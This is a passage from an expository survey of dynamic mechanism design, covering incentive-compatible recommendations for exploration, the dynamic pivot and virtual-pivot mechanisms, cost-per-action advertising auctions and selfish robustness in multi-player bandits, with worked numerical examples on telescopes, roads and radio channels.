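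Doval and Smolin's last theorem shows what records add when there is a single, perfectly patient participant. The designer only has to make sure that she cannot gain from lies that leave the frequencies of her reports unchanged. She also has to find the mechanism worthwhile only on average over her good and bad days, instead of on each day, because the designer can exclude her forever if she refuses once. Records don't let the designer conceal more. Its disclosures still can't depend on her private information, and she still has to be willing to follow the rule given what she has learned from them. If the designer can use payments, records don't even let it allocate the goods in new ways.

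### What a recommendation gives away

The planner in the channel example also uses private information, since it sees all three users' reports. It sends the user with the highest estimate to channel 1. When it sends B to channel 2, B can infer that another user's estimate of channel 1 is above its own 0.8. If the channel is equally good for everyone, as Li and Duan assume, this gives B reason to raise its estimate of the channel it is supposed to avoid.

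Suppose B works out that A's estimate is 0.9, from ten tries. B combines this with its own 8 successes in 10 tries and gets an estimate of 17 in 20, or 0.85. Joining A on channel 1 is now worth 0.425, so B's gain from disobeying rises from 0.10 to 0.125. With an outside option of 0.20 and a planner who notices every breach, the δ needed to deter B rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If A's estimate came from a thousand tries, B's estimate would rise to about 0.90 and the δ needed to 0.60. A reviewer who used only B's own report would approve the mechanism for a user with δ = 0.55, but that user would disobey after working out A's estimate.

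Recommendations can influence people without payments or punishments if the designer knows more than they do. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a line of research on platforms that want their visitors to explore. Each visitor comes once and would rather use earlier visitors' discoveries than explore. If a platform publishes everything it knows, visitors always take the option that looks best, and they can settle on a poor one.

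A small example shows how a platform can do better. Road 1 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.4 to every driver, and road 2 is worth 0.5 on average. The first driver takes road 1 and reports its value. If it was worth 0.4, the platform sends the second driver to road 2. If it was worth 1, the platform still sends her to road 2 one time in five, to learn about it. When she hears "road 2", she calculates that road 1 is bad with probability 5/6, so it is worth 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Road 2 is worth the same, so she has no reason to disobey.

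The method has limits even with new drivers. It fails if road 1 is always better by a margin that doesn't depend on road 1's quality, because then no result from road 1 could make road 2 look attractive. The number of drivers that existing methods need can grow exponentially with the number of roads. The method also doesn't work on the first driver if she returns. She knows road 1 is worth 1, so when the platform sends her to road 2, she realizes it is using her to explore, and she refuses.

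### Drivers who come back

Navigation services usually share all their traffic reports, which drivers use to pick the fastest road. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) models short-sighted drivers who arrive one at a time and choose between a safe road and several risky ones, whose condition changes over time. When a risky road seems bad, nobody takes it, so nobody finds out when it has improved. The usual measure of such waste is the *price of anarchy*, the worst possible ratio of the total cost when people choose for themselves to the lowest total cost a planner could achieve. If a driver arrives in every period and future costs are discounted by a factor of δ per period, the ratio is above 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 for δ = 0.95.

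The remedy is to hide the latest reports when drivers would explore too little and to show them when drivers would crowd onto the risky roads. The ratio then stays below 1/(1 − δ/2), or about 1.9 for δ = 0.95, and is never above 2. This works because each driver relies on the platform for news, so it may not work for regular commuters, who have their own information about the roads.

Li and Duan separately model commuters who travel every day and care about all their future trips. The delay on a road is its condition plus the share of drivers who use it. Yesterday's users of a risky road know whether it was good or bad. The others can work this out a day later by seeing whether those drivers went back, so hiding traffic reports only postpones the news. Li and Duan prove that both sharing and hiding the reports can be arbitrarily wasteful in the extreme case where the bad state causes very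 long delays and rarely ends, and drivers are so patient that they care about finding out when it does.

They also argue that fixed recommendations based on the best overall plan don't help. That plan always keeps a few drivers on every road to monitor it, so a driver sent to a risky road learns only that the plan sends someone there, which she already knew. This argument assumes that she ignores how much more often she would get this recommendation if the road were good. Drivers in Li and Duan's proposed mechanism do make that inference, and the mechanism depends on it.

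The platform in their mechanism keeps its reports on road conditions secret but publishes how many drivers used each road the previous day. Drivers who have just found a risky road in good condition may do as they like. The platform gives each of the others a random recommendation, with probabilities that depend on the road's condition. Suppose 20 per cent of drivers used the only risky road yesterday and 60 per cent would use it if everyone knew it was good. If it is good, the platform recommends it to half of the remaining 80 per cent, bringing the total to 60 per cent. If it is bad, the platform recommends it to only one driver in a hundred, so that someone keeps checking its condition.

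A driver who thought the risky road was equally likely to be good or bad, and who is told to take it, now thinks it is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) = 0.98. She can work out what the platform knows from its recommendation, and this makes her want to follow it. A driver told to take the safe road learns less. She thinks the risky road is bad with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.5) = 0.66, whereas Li and Duan write that she becomes almost certain of it. She still has no reason to disobey. If the safe road costs 1 plus its share of traffic and a good risky road costs 0.8 plus its share, both cost 1.4 when 60% of drivers take the risky road. Switching would therefore gain her nothing if the risky road is good, and she would lose if it is bad.

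Li and Duan conclude that their mechanism is *interim individually rational*, which means that before each trip, given what she has seen herself, a driver expects taking part not to raise her travel cost. Their proof compares only the costs of the current trip, although their drivers also care about later trips and might take a risky road to learn something useful for them. This is probably harmless here, because a good road fills up until it costs as much as the safe one, or until every driver is on a good road, so knowing about it early wouldn't lower the cost of the next trip.

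With *N* risky roads, the mechanism's price of anarchy is

$$1+\frac{1}{4N+3},$$

and no mechanism that relies on information alone can guarantee less. A case with one risky road shows why. Suppose the road costs nothing when it is good, apart from its traffic, and that it almost never turns bad. The safe road costs 1 plus its traffic. All the drivers take the risky road and pay 1 each, and nobody gains by moving to the safe road. A planner would send a quarter of them to the safe road, which lowers the average cost to ¼ × 1.25 + ¾ × 0.75 = 0.875. The ratio is 1/0.875 = 8/7, as the formula predicts. The platform can't improve on this by withholding information, because every driver was on the good road yesterday and knows what it is like.

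Li and Duan tested the mechanism in simulations based on traffic data for eight roads in Shanghai. Across 100 runs of two and a half hours each, its average cost was less than 5 per cent above the lowest possible. Sharing all reports cost about 20 per cent more than the minimum, and hiding them cost about 40 per cent more. The simulated drivers behaved as the model predicts, so the results don't show whether real drivers would follow the recommendations.

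The mechanism needs the kind of congestion in which self-interested drivers spread out once they know which roads are good. The platform then only has to give the right number of them this information. Li and Duan claim that information alone fails for shared channels, and their mechanism there adds payments.

### Users who do not know their place in the queue

All these calculations assume that the participants and the designer agree on the odds, for instance on how often a risky road turns bad. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, a platform makes a recommendation to one new customer after another. The customers may hold different and even contradictory beliefs about the options, and the platform doesn't need to know them. Customers follow the recommendations because they don't know exactly how many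 others came before them.

Suppose a platform tells 300 of its 1,000 customers to take road 2. Road 2 is better than road 1 by 0.1 for 250 of them and worse by 0.3 for the other 50, whom the platform is using to explore. A customer who is equally likely to be any of the 300 gains (250 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.3)/300 = 0.033 on average by obeying. A customer who knows that she is seventh and that the platform explores early expects to lose 0.3 by obeying.

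*Swap regret* measures how much more the platform's customers would have earned in total if, for each recommendation, everyone who received it had taken the single option that was best for that group. If swap regret is zero, a customer who thinks she is equally likely to be at any position in the sequence cannot gain by disobeying, whatever she believes about the options. Platforms can keep swap regret low over many stretches of the sequence at once, which covers customers with different beliefs about their position.

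Real learning rules have some regret, so obedience is only approximately optimal. Ramalingam and colleagues assume that each customer thinks every option has at least a probability α of being the best by at least a margin Δ, because otherwise no recommendation could persuade her to take it. If she also believes that the options' average rewards don't change over time, the most she can expect to gain by disobeying is of the order

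$$\varepsilon = \frac{r+c}{\alpha\,(\Delta-r-c)} .$$

Here *r* is the platform's average regret over the positions she considers possible. The term *c* is √(ln *K*/*L*) if there are *K* options and she thinks she is equally likely to be at any of *L* positions. If she believes rewards drift slowly, a further term grows with the speed of the drift and with her uncertainty about her position. The actual rewards, however, can change in any way.

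Ramalingam and colleagues consider this uncertainty mild. In their example, a customer knows that she is number 113,495, give or take about 500. The guarantee needs far more uncertainty than that to be useful. Over a stretch of *L* customers out of *T*, the average regret of such rules is roughly √*T*/*L*, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million customers, four options, rewards between 0 and 1, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, a customer who could be at any position might gain about 0.11 by disobeying. If she can narrow her position down to 100,000 places, the bound on her gain is 0.74, which guarantees little. With 1,000 places, the bound doesn't apply.

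The result also depends on each customer coming only once. Her only evidence is the recommendation, whereas a returning user also remembers what happened last time. User B takes part in every round, so it can count the rounds and has its own record of how often each channel worked. The planner therefore cannot rely on User B's uncertainty about its place in the sequence to keep it obedient.

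## Setting payments that make honesty best in every round

A planner can't hide much for long from users who keep coming back, but if it can charge money, it can also keep them honest by setting prices that remove the gain from lying. The village's bridge rule does this for a single decision by charging each villager the part of the cost that the others' reports don't cover. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the idea to many rounds. In each round, every participant pays for the loss its presence in that round causes the others, including what they lose later.

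### What a participant adds and what it costs the others

Participants report their current information in every round, and the designer then decides who gets what. Let θ stand for everybody's information. The social value W(θ) is the highest total value, discounted and averaged over future news, that all the participants can get from now on, leaving payments out. W₋ᵢ(θ) is the highest total that the others could get if participant *i* were not there. The difference is *i*'s marginal contribution:

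$$M_i(\theta)=W(\theta)-W_{-i}(\theta).$$

If *i* can always expect a payoff of exactly $M_i$ from now on, it gains only when the group gains. The designer therefore has to work out how much of $M_i$ should reach *i* in the current round. This amount is the flow marginal contribution $m_i$, defined by

$$M_i(\theta_t)=m_i(\theta_t)+\delta\,E[M_i(\theta_{t+1})].$$

Let *a* be the best decision for the group in round *t*, and let $v_j(a)$ be its value to participant *j* in that round. Since W(θ_t) is the sum of these values plus $\delta E[W(\theta_{t+1})]$, the definition gives

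$$m_i=\sum_j v_j(a)+\delta\,E[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})\mid a]-W_{-i}(\theta_t).$$

The payment is whatever leaves *i* with $m_i$, namely $v_i(a)-m_i$:

$$p_i=W_{-i}(\theta_t)-\Bigl(\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a)+\delta\,E[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})\mid a]\Bigr).$$

The first term is what the others could get from now on without *i*. The bracket is what they get if *i* takes part in this round and then leaves. The others can't do better than $W_{-i}$, so the payment is never negative and the designer never has to put money in. As in the bridge rule, *i*'s report affects its payment only by changing the decision.

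### Three groups and one telescope

Suppose three research groups each need a telescope for one night. The night is worth 10 to group X, 8 to Y and 5 to Z, and each night of delay multiplies its value by δ = 0.9. The best plan serves them in that order and has a social value of 10 + 7.2 + 4.05 = 21.25.

If X weren't there, Y and Z would get a total value of 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5. With X taking the first night, Y and Z each get their night one day later, which lowers their total to 11.25, so X pays the difference of 1.25. On the second night, Y delays only Z and pays 5 − 4.5 = 0.50. Z delays nobody and pays nothing.

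| Group | Value | Night | Payment | Payoff, discounted to the first night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Y | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4.05 |

If there were only one night to sell, X would have to pay 8, because it would deprive Y of the telescope altogether.

X could report 7 to go second and pay less. It would then pay 0.50 on the second night and end up with 0.9 × 9.50 = 8.55, less than the 8.75 it gets by being honest. Y could report 11 to go first. This would delay X and Z, lowering their combined value from 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 to 13.05, so Y would pay the difference of 1.45 and end up with 6.55 instead of 6.75. Each lie leaves the liar 0.20 worse off, which equals the loss to the three groups together, because serving Y before X lowers their total value from 21.25 to 21.05.

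This is true in general. Suppose a false report from *i* leads the designer to some decision *d*, and *i* is honest afterwards. Adding *i*'s value, its payment and its discounted marginal contribution from the next round gives

$$\sum_j v_j(d)+\delta\,E[W(\theta_{t+1})\mid d]-W_{-i}(\theta_t).$$

Participant *i* can't influence the last term. The rest is the group's total value from choosing *d* now and following the best plan afterwards, and an honest report leads the designer to the decision that maximizes it. The designer uses only current reports, so the argument also holds for a participant that has lied before. By the one-shot deviation principle, participants can't gain from longer plans for lying either.

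An ordinary auction can sometimes produce the same payments. Suppose the groups bid for each night, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and every group knows what the nights are worth to the others. On the second night, Z can have the telescope free a day later, so it bids up to 5 − 4.5 = 0.50, and Y pays that amount. On the first night, Y expects to win the next day at 0.50, so it bids up to 8 − 0.9 × 7.50 = 1.25, and X pays that amount.

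The auction fails if X has a new observation worth 10 every night. Y's single job is worth only 8, so the best plan never serves Y, and X pays 0.1 × 8 = 0.80 a night under the pivot mechanism. In the auction, if Y expects never to win, it would bid up to 8 every night, leaving X with 2 a night, or a discounted total of 20. X would rather let Y win once and then use the telescope for free, which is worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. The auction therefore gives Y a night that is worth more to X.

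### Bidders who learn by using the good

Bergemann and Välimäki apply the mechanism to an item that the designer leases out in every round. Bidders don't know how much the item is worth to them and learn more only in rounds they win. Choosing who gets the item is therefore a bandit problem in which each bidder is an arm.

Suppose bidder S knows that the item is worth 0.6 to it in every round. For bidder N, the item is worth either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability, and one use reveals which. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, giving the item to S forever is worth 6. Trying N first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.7, so N should get the item although N's expected value today is lower.

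The general rule for choosing the winner uses a number called the Gittins index, which measures the best average payoff a bidder could produce per discounted round if the designer could stop at any time:

$$\gamma_i=\max_{\tau}\frac{E\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\tau}\delta^l v_{i,l}\right]}{E\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\tau}\delta^l\right]}.$$

Here τ is the round at which the designer stops, which can depend on what the bidder has learned. S's index is 0.6. For N, the best plan is to stop after one round if the news is bad and never stop otherwise, which gives an index of 5/5.5 = 0.91. The designer can compute each bidder's index from that bidder's reports alone, and the bidder with the highest index wins.

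Giving the item to *i* teaches nothing about the other bidders and only makes them wait one round. The winner therefore pays

$$p_i=W_{-i}-\delta W_{-i}=(1-\delta)\,W_{-i},$$

and the losers pay nothing. N pays 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 for an item that it expects to be worth 0.5. It accepts the expected loss of 0.1 because, if the news is good, it will gain 0.4 in every later round, which is worth 1.8 on average today. Its total of 1.7 is exactly what it adds to the social value, 7.7 − 6.

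With two bidders, the price is always the other bidder's current expected value, but with more bidders it can be higher. If a second newcomer just like N joins, the others' social value without N is 7.7, so N's price rises to 0.77, although neither rival expects the item to be worth more than 0.6. The extra 0.17 is the value of being able to try the second newcomer and go back to S if the results are bad. The winner's price doesn't change while it keeps winning, whatever it learns about its own value.

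Bidders who receive nothing may still have to pay if the designer delays a decision because of them. In their survey, Bergemann and Välimäki give an example in which the designer can allocate an item only once and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the item is worth 0.6 to one bidder, while the other will learn in the next round whether it is worth 1 or 0, each equally likely. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72, so the designer waits. Both bidders pay for the delay in the first round, although neither receives the item then. The second pays 0.06, because without the second bidder the first would have had 0.6 at once. The first pays 0.05, because without the first bidder the second would have had an expected 0.5 at once.

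### Honest given today's news

These payments make the mechanism *periodic ex post* incentive compatible. In every round, honesty is a participant's best choice whatever the others currently know and whatever anyone has reported in the past, as long as the others are honest from now on. X wouldn't change its report if it saw the reports from Y and Z. The designer can therefore publish all the reports, even though participants return in later rounds. A weaker version of the condition, often called Bayesian or interim, requires only that honesty be best on average, given what a participant expects the others to know.

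"Periodic" means that the guarantee covers only information that has already arrived. If N pays 0.6 and finds the item worthless, it will wish it had reported less interest, but it couldn't have known the item was worthless when it reported.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of the bridge rule, under which honesty is best even if everybody else lies. Suppose X knows that Z will report 5 tonight but, by mistake, 0 tomorrow. X could then pretend to be less eager tonight and get the second night for free, gaining 9 instead of the 8.75 from honesty. Bergemann and Välimäki note that efficient mechanisms over many rounds generally lack the stronger property. Unlike the bridge rule, they also require the designer to know how each participant's information changes and how the designer's own decisions affect those changes.

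The designer must know δ too. If it calculates the telescope payments with δ = 0.9, X gets 8.75 by being honest and δ × 9.50 by going second, so X would rather lie and wait if its own δ is above 0.92. Y gets δ × 7.50 by being honest and 6.55 by jumping the queue, so it lies if its δ is below 0.87. A designer who has to guess δ has little room for error, at least when the payments are this small. It matters less if participants misjudge each other, because X's calculation doesn't depend on how patient Y is.

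The designer needs to commit only to the current round's payments, because the best plan from any round onwards is still the best plan when that round arrives. The designer could collect the same discounted amounts earlier or later, but a bond at the start could deter participants, and a low price now with more to pay later would attract someone who wants the item only today. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that their mechanism is the only efficient one that keeps participants honest and willing to stay whatever has happened in earlier rounds, and in which those who no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive money. The proof assumes that participants could have a wide range of preferences, including wanting one particular decision today and nothing later.

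### Keeping the money among the participants

The designer collects 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.70 from the telescope groups, discounted to the first night. Returning this money could give a group a reason to lie if its refund depended on its report. That is awkward for partners in a joint project, who have no outsider to take the money. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey describes a mechanism that Susan Athey and Ilya Segal designed for this case.

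Athey and Segal start with a simple but expensive rule that pays each participant the total value the others get in each round. Everyone then receives the whole social value, so nobody gains by misleading the designer. This works even if one participant's information is evidence about another's. In the telescope example, however, each group would end up with 21.25, and the designer would have to pay 42.5.

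To balance the budget, Athey and Segal pay a participant only for the change in the others' expected value that its new report causes, and make another participant pay the same amount. Suppose a firm is equally likely to report low or high costs for a joint project, and the others' expected future value is 6 if its costs are low and 4 if they are high, so the average before the report is 5. The firm receives 1 from its neighbour if it reports low costs and pays its neighbour 1 if it reports high costs. The firm therefore bears the effect of its report on the others, so it has reason to be honest. The neighbour's expected payment is zero whatever it has reported, so funding the payment gives it no reason to lie.

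The averages have to be those that hold just before the report. If the designer used averages from the start of the project, the firm would know more about the others by the time it reports than those averages reflect, and could gain by lying.

Honesty in this mechanism is best only on average over the others' news. The mechanism also can't always make everyone want to take part. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, in a one-off sale between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, no mechanism can in general be efficient, balance its budget and make both sides willing to join. Repetition can help. Bergemann and Välimäki report that Athey and Segal give conditions under which participants stay because they would lose too much later by leaving. Participants have to be patient, and their information has to keep changing, so that nobody's present circumstances matter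 much in the long run. Under such conditions, no outsider has to enforce the payments. Athey and Segal's model also covers actions the designer can't see, which the pivot mechanism does not.

### Charging at the start for what participants will learn later

A seller usually wants to maximize revenue, not total value. *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2013) combines the pivot payments with Roger Myerson's theory of one-off auctions. Its main example is an advertiser that knows from the start how much profit it makes on a sale, but can learn how often an advertisement leads to a sale only by advertising. The value of showing the advertisement is the product of the two.

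In Myerson's theory, a seller who wants the most revenue has to leave some profit to buyers with high values, since they could otherwise pretend to have low ones. The seller reduces this profit by selling less to buyers with low values. Kakade and colleagues do the same by giving each participant a weight that depends on its first report. If the profit per sale *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is

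$$\alpha(s)=1-\frac{1-s}{s}=2-\frac1s,$$

which is 1 for *s* = 1, 0.75 for *s* = 0.8 and 0.33 for *s* = 0.6. Participants with a weight of zero or less get nothing. From then on, the seller runs the pivot mechanism with every value multiplied by its owner's weight and every payment divided by it. A high weight wins more often and pays less each time, and the seller charges for it at the start.

With one buyer, the mechanism is a menu of fee and price pairs. The buyer picks a pair, pays the fee at once, and can then buy one item per round at that price. The price is the seller's cost divided by the buyer's weight.

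Suppose an item costs the seller 0.10 to produce and is worth *s* × *b* to the buyer, where *b* changes every round and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buying starts in the round after the buyer pays the fee, and δ = 0.9. Three of the options on the menu are:

| Buyer's *s* | Fee at the start | Price per item | Buyer's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
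| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Buyers sort themselves by the option they choose. A buyer with *s* = 0.8 picks the middle option because it would get less from the top one (0.93) or the bottom one (0.84). The menu earns the seller 0.76 on average, compared with 0.64 from the best single price without a fee. The price never changes, and Kakade and colleagues show that this is best even if the seller knows the buyer's value will rise or fall over time.

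The buyer learns *b* privately in every round but earns nothing extra from doing so. When it signs the contract, it knows no more about future values of *b* than the seller does, so the seller can charge in advance for what they are worth on average. In *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*, an earlier version of the paper, Kakade and colleagues conclude that a search engine loses no revenue by being unable to see sales on advertisers' websites.

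This works only if the seller keeps its promise. Once a buyer with *s* = 1 has paid its fee of 1.82, the seller makes no profit on any item it sells to that buyer, so it would like to raise the price. A buyer who expects a price increase won't pay the fee. The pivot mechanism requires no long-term promise.

Kakade and colleagues use two steps to prove that participants are honest, and the method is useful for other mechanisms too. They first make honesty best in every round after the first, whatever has happened before. They do this by letting participants report their whole history again each time, so a participant that lied earlier can correct itself. But the first report permanently fixes the weight, so a later correction doesn't undo the effect of a first-round lie on the weight. The second step is to make honesty best in the first round, given that participants will be honest later.

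This leaves one kind of deviation to check in the first round. Let *U*(*x′*, *x*) be the expected total payoff of a participant whose true type is *x*, who first reports *x′* and is honest from then on. The mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if

$$U(x,x)\ \ge\ U(x',x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }x'.$$

Kakade and colleagues break this into two conditions that are easier to check. The first is that the payoff of honest participants must rise with their type at the same rate as the expected value of what they receive. This fixes the total payments up to a constant. The second is *interval dominance*. For understatement, it requires that the value of what a participant receives rise at least as much over the range of types from *x′* to *x* when everyone in the range first reports honestly as when everyone in it first reports *x′*. On the menu above, a buyer who understates *s*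 faces a higher price and buys less often, so the condition holds.

The method relies on the first piece of information being independent of later news and entering the value as a factor or an added term. Kakade and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A buyer knows *s*, between 0 and 1, and later receives one of two equally likely pieces of news. With constants chosen for illustration, the item is worth *s* + 2 after "plain" news and 10*s* after "special" news. If the seller could see the news, it would always sell after plain news, but after special news only if *s* is at least 0.5.

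When the news is private, a buyer with *s* = 0.5 can first claim that *s* = 0 and then report each of the two kinds of news as the other. The buyer then gets the item when it is worth 5 and not when it is worth 2.5. Because the two kinds of news are equally likely, the buyer expects to pay the same as an honest buyer with *s* = 0, and gains 1.25 on average compared with being honest throughout. This is a double deviation, since the first lie is useful only with the second. In such cases, the seller has to accept less revenue than it could get if it observed the news.

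### When nobody knows the values in advance

All these mechanisms require the designer to know the probabilities that govern participants' information. Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra (2007) drop this requirement in *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*. They consider search advertisers who pay per sale instead of per click, because people can fake clicks to cost a rival money or to earn a share of the revenue. The search engine sees the clicks but not the sales, so an advertiser can save money by hiding sales. The advertiser also doesn't know what an advertisement will bring in until it has run.

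In each round *t*, the search engine has a small probability η(*t*), which falls over time, of giving the space to a random advertiser for free. Otherwise, it gives the space to the advertiser with the highest estimated value. The winner then reports what the advertisement was worth, and the search engine updates its estimates.

The price has to be low enough that a winner with bad luck doesn't lose money, and it can't depend on the winner's latest report, which would reward understatement. Nazerzadeh and colleagues therefore keep a running account. Whenever an advertiser wins, it pays whatever brings its total payments up to

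$$\sum_{k<t}\min\{\text{the best rival's value in round }k\text{ as now estimated},\ \text{its own value as estimated in round }k\},$$

where the sum covers the rounds it has won in the past, apart from the free ones. Suppose an advertiser with an estimate of 0.9 has won ten times while its best rival's estimate was 0.8. At its tenth win, it has paid 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. If the rival's estimate has dropped to 0.7 by the advertiser's eleventh win, it owes 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 in total, so it gets 0.2 back. An advertiser's total payments never exceed the total value that it has reported, either when its values are independent draws from a fixed distribution or when they drift at random.

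An advertiser that lies can gain only from errors in the search engine's estimates and from not paying for its last win. Nazerzadeh and colleagues prove that if the errors add up to much less than the value of the free advertisements, this total gain becomes a negligible share of what an honest advertiser earns as the number of rounds grows. The search engine's revenue similarly approaches that of a second-price auction in which every advertiser knows its expected value.

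These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the long run can be very long. For values drawn from a fixed distribution, the proof sets

$$\eta(t)=\min\{1,\ n\,t^{-\varepsilon}(\ln t)^{1+\varepsilon}\}$$

for *n* advertisers, with ε at most 1/3. Even with ε = 1/3 and three advertisers, the search engine gives away practically every advertisement for the first million rounds, and still one in six after a billion. A search engine could explore much less in practice, but the proof would then not apply. The guarantee also concerns undiscounted totals, so it says little about an advertiser that cares mainly about the next few weeks.

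Advertisers can also exploit the free advertisements by opening new accounts to get more of them. Nazerzadeh and colleagues suggest charging newcomers per click until they have a reliable record. They also let advertisers submit their own bids if these are at least as accurate as the search engine's estimates.

### What each mechanism assumes

All four mechanisms require monetary payments and participants who value an extra dollar the same whether they are rich or poor. Each participant's news must also be independent of the others' news, except in Athey and Segal's expensive first version.

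| Mechanism | What the designer must know | What the designer must commit to | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot | δ and how each participant's information evolves | this round's payments | every round, whatever the others now know |
| Athey and Segal | the same | the payment rule, unless participants are patient enough to enforce it themselves | every round, on average over the others' news |
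| Virtual-pivot | the same, and the distribution of first reports | the whole contract from the start | every round, whatever the others now know |
| Nazerzadeh and colleagues | no probabilities, but the values must be possible to estimate | the running accounts | approximately, over a long run |

The example of three users and four radio channels shows why these assumptions matter. If the users' estimates stay the same, the pivot payments are easy to calculate. Without A, the best plan would put B on channel 1 and C on channel 2, for a total of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 per round. With A on channel 1, B and C get 0.4 between them, so A pays the difference, 0.6, the same as in Li and Duan's mechanism. B and C don't reduce anyone else's value, so they pay nothing.

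Reporting honestly is best for B. If B claimed that channel 1 is worth 1 to it, it would get the channel but pay 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, leaving it with 0.1 instead of 0.2. But B can report honestly, then ignore the recommendation and share channel 1 with A. This is worth 0.4 to B, twice what it gets by obeying. The pivot mechanism does not prevent this, because Bergemann and Välimäki assume that the designer decides who gets what.

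Independence also fails if each channel is equally good for everyone, since A's results are then evidence of how well the channel would work for B. If the planner pooled all the results, each of the three users' estimates of channel 1 would be 21 in 25, or 0.84, and A would pay 0.64 for it. By hiding two of its nine successes, A could lower the estimate to 0.76 and its payment to 0.56. A planner using the pivot payments on shared channels would therefore need other evidence of how well each channel works and a way to see which channel each user is on.

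## Detecting deviations from noisy evidence and punishing them

A planner can punish a user for leaving its channel only if somebody notices, and in many radio networks nobody can see which channel each user is on. A device may see only whether its own message got through, so when a message fails, it can't tell whether the channel was bad or busy. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) studies what users can enforce among themselves, without a planner or payments, and how this depends on what else they can see.

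In their model, a collision destroys every message involved, whereas Li and Duan let one of the colliding users through. Each user wants the highest total undiscounted payoff over *T* rounds. In an example close to the running one, three users share four channels worth 0.80, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.05 to everyone. If they take turns on the three best channels, each earns 0.40 a round on average. A rule is efficient if the users' total payoff falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows more slowly than *T*. It is robust if any single user who ignores it gains at most an amount that also grows more slowly than *T*.

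### When users see only their own results

No rule is both efficient and robust if users see only their own payoffs. Suppose a rule is efficient for any number of users and any channel qualities, but one of the three users ignores it and stays on channel 1 forever. The other two collide with that user whenever they try channel 1, so they always get nothing there. They would see the same thing if there were only two users and channel 1 never worked, and in that case an efficient rule must keep them off channel 1 in almost every round. Since they can't tell the two cases apart, they also stay away when the channel is good, and the greedy user earns 0.80 a round. The three best channels yield only 1.20 in total, so when everyone follows the rule, at least one user gets 0.40 or less and would do better by being greedy.

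The proof relies on users not knowing how many others there are, and on the greedy user knowing which channel is best. Boursier and Perchet leave open whether a rule could withstand selfish users who first have to learn which channel is best.

Users should avoid a channel that is broken or blocked by a jammer, someone who blocks channels out of malice, but they should not give up a channel to a greedy user. If they leave whenever a channel seems jammed, a selfish user can pose as a jammer and keep the best channel to itself.

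### When users can also measure the channel

Some devices can listen to a channel before they transmit. If the channel was clear, a failed message indicates a collision. Boursier and Perchet show that this information is enough for a rule that needs no punishment.

The users first choose channels at random and estimate how many users there are from how often they collide. With four channels and three users, each message collides with probability 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44, and no other number of users would produce that rate. They then draw places in a queue and rotate through the channels that look best, each user one step behind another. When it is a user's turn on the third-best channel, it sometimes tries a channel outside the top three that might be better.

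Once the users know which channels are best, the two honest users always occupy two of the three good channels, and the free channel changes every round. A greedy user who stays on channel 1 collides in two rounds out of three and earns 0.27. It does best by moving to the free channel each round, which is the same as following the rule. Rules that give each user a permanent channel lack this property, because users compete for channel 1.

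A selfish user can still gain a little while the others are learning, for instance by leaving the exploration to them. Boursier and Perchet prove that this gain is at most of order log *T*, even for a user who knows every channel's quality from the start. However, the constants in the bound are large. One term is proportional to log *T* times the cube of the number of channels times the ratio of the best channel's quality to the worst's, and here the last two factors multiply to 64 × 16 = 1,024. Even if the theorem's unstated constant were 1, this term would be about 9,400 after 10,000 rounds, when an honest user has earned only 4,000, and about 14,100 after a million rounds, when an honest user has earned 400,000.

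### When users can see collisions too

Devices that detect every collision directly can use collisions to communicate. A device deliberately collides with another to send a 1 and stays away to send a 0. Sharing measurements this way greatly reduces the total exploration users need, but it also gives a selfish user new ways to cheat.

A selfish user can corrupt another user's message by adding collisions, which can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0. Boursier and Perchet therefore have the receiver repeat each message to the sender. If A sends B 1001 and C changes it to 1101, B repeats 1101, and C cannot change the second digit back to 0. A sees that the repeated message differs from the original and knows that somebody interfered.

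C could also report false estimates. Two users act as leaders and collect everyone's estimates. For each channel, they drop the highest and the lowest and average the rest. If A reports 0.80 for channel 1, B reports 0.78 and C reports 0.10, the leaders use 0.78. C could send the two leaders different estimates, so they compare what they received.

If any of these checks fails, all the users punish until the last round. They don't know who cheated, because collisions are anonymous, so the punishment has to make every user worse off than if everyone had followed the rule. Choosing channels at random would not do this, because a selfish user who stayed on channel 1 would avoid colliding with the other two with probability (3/4)² and earn 0.45, more than the 0.40 it gets by cooperating.

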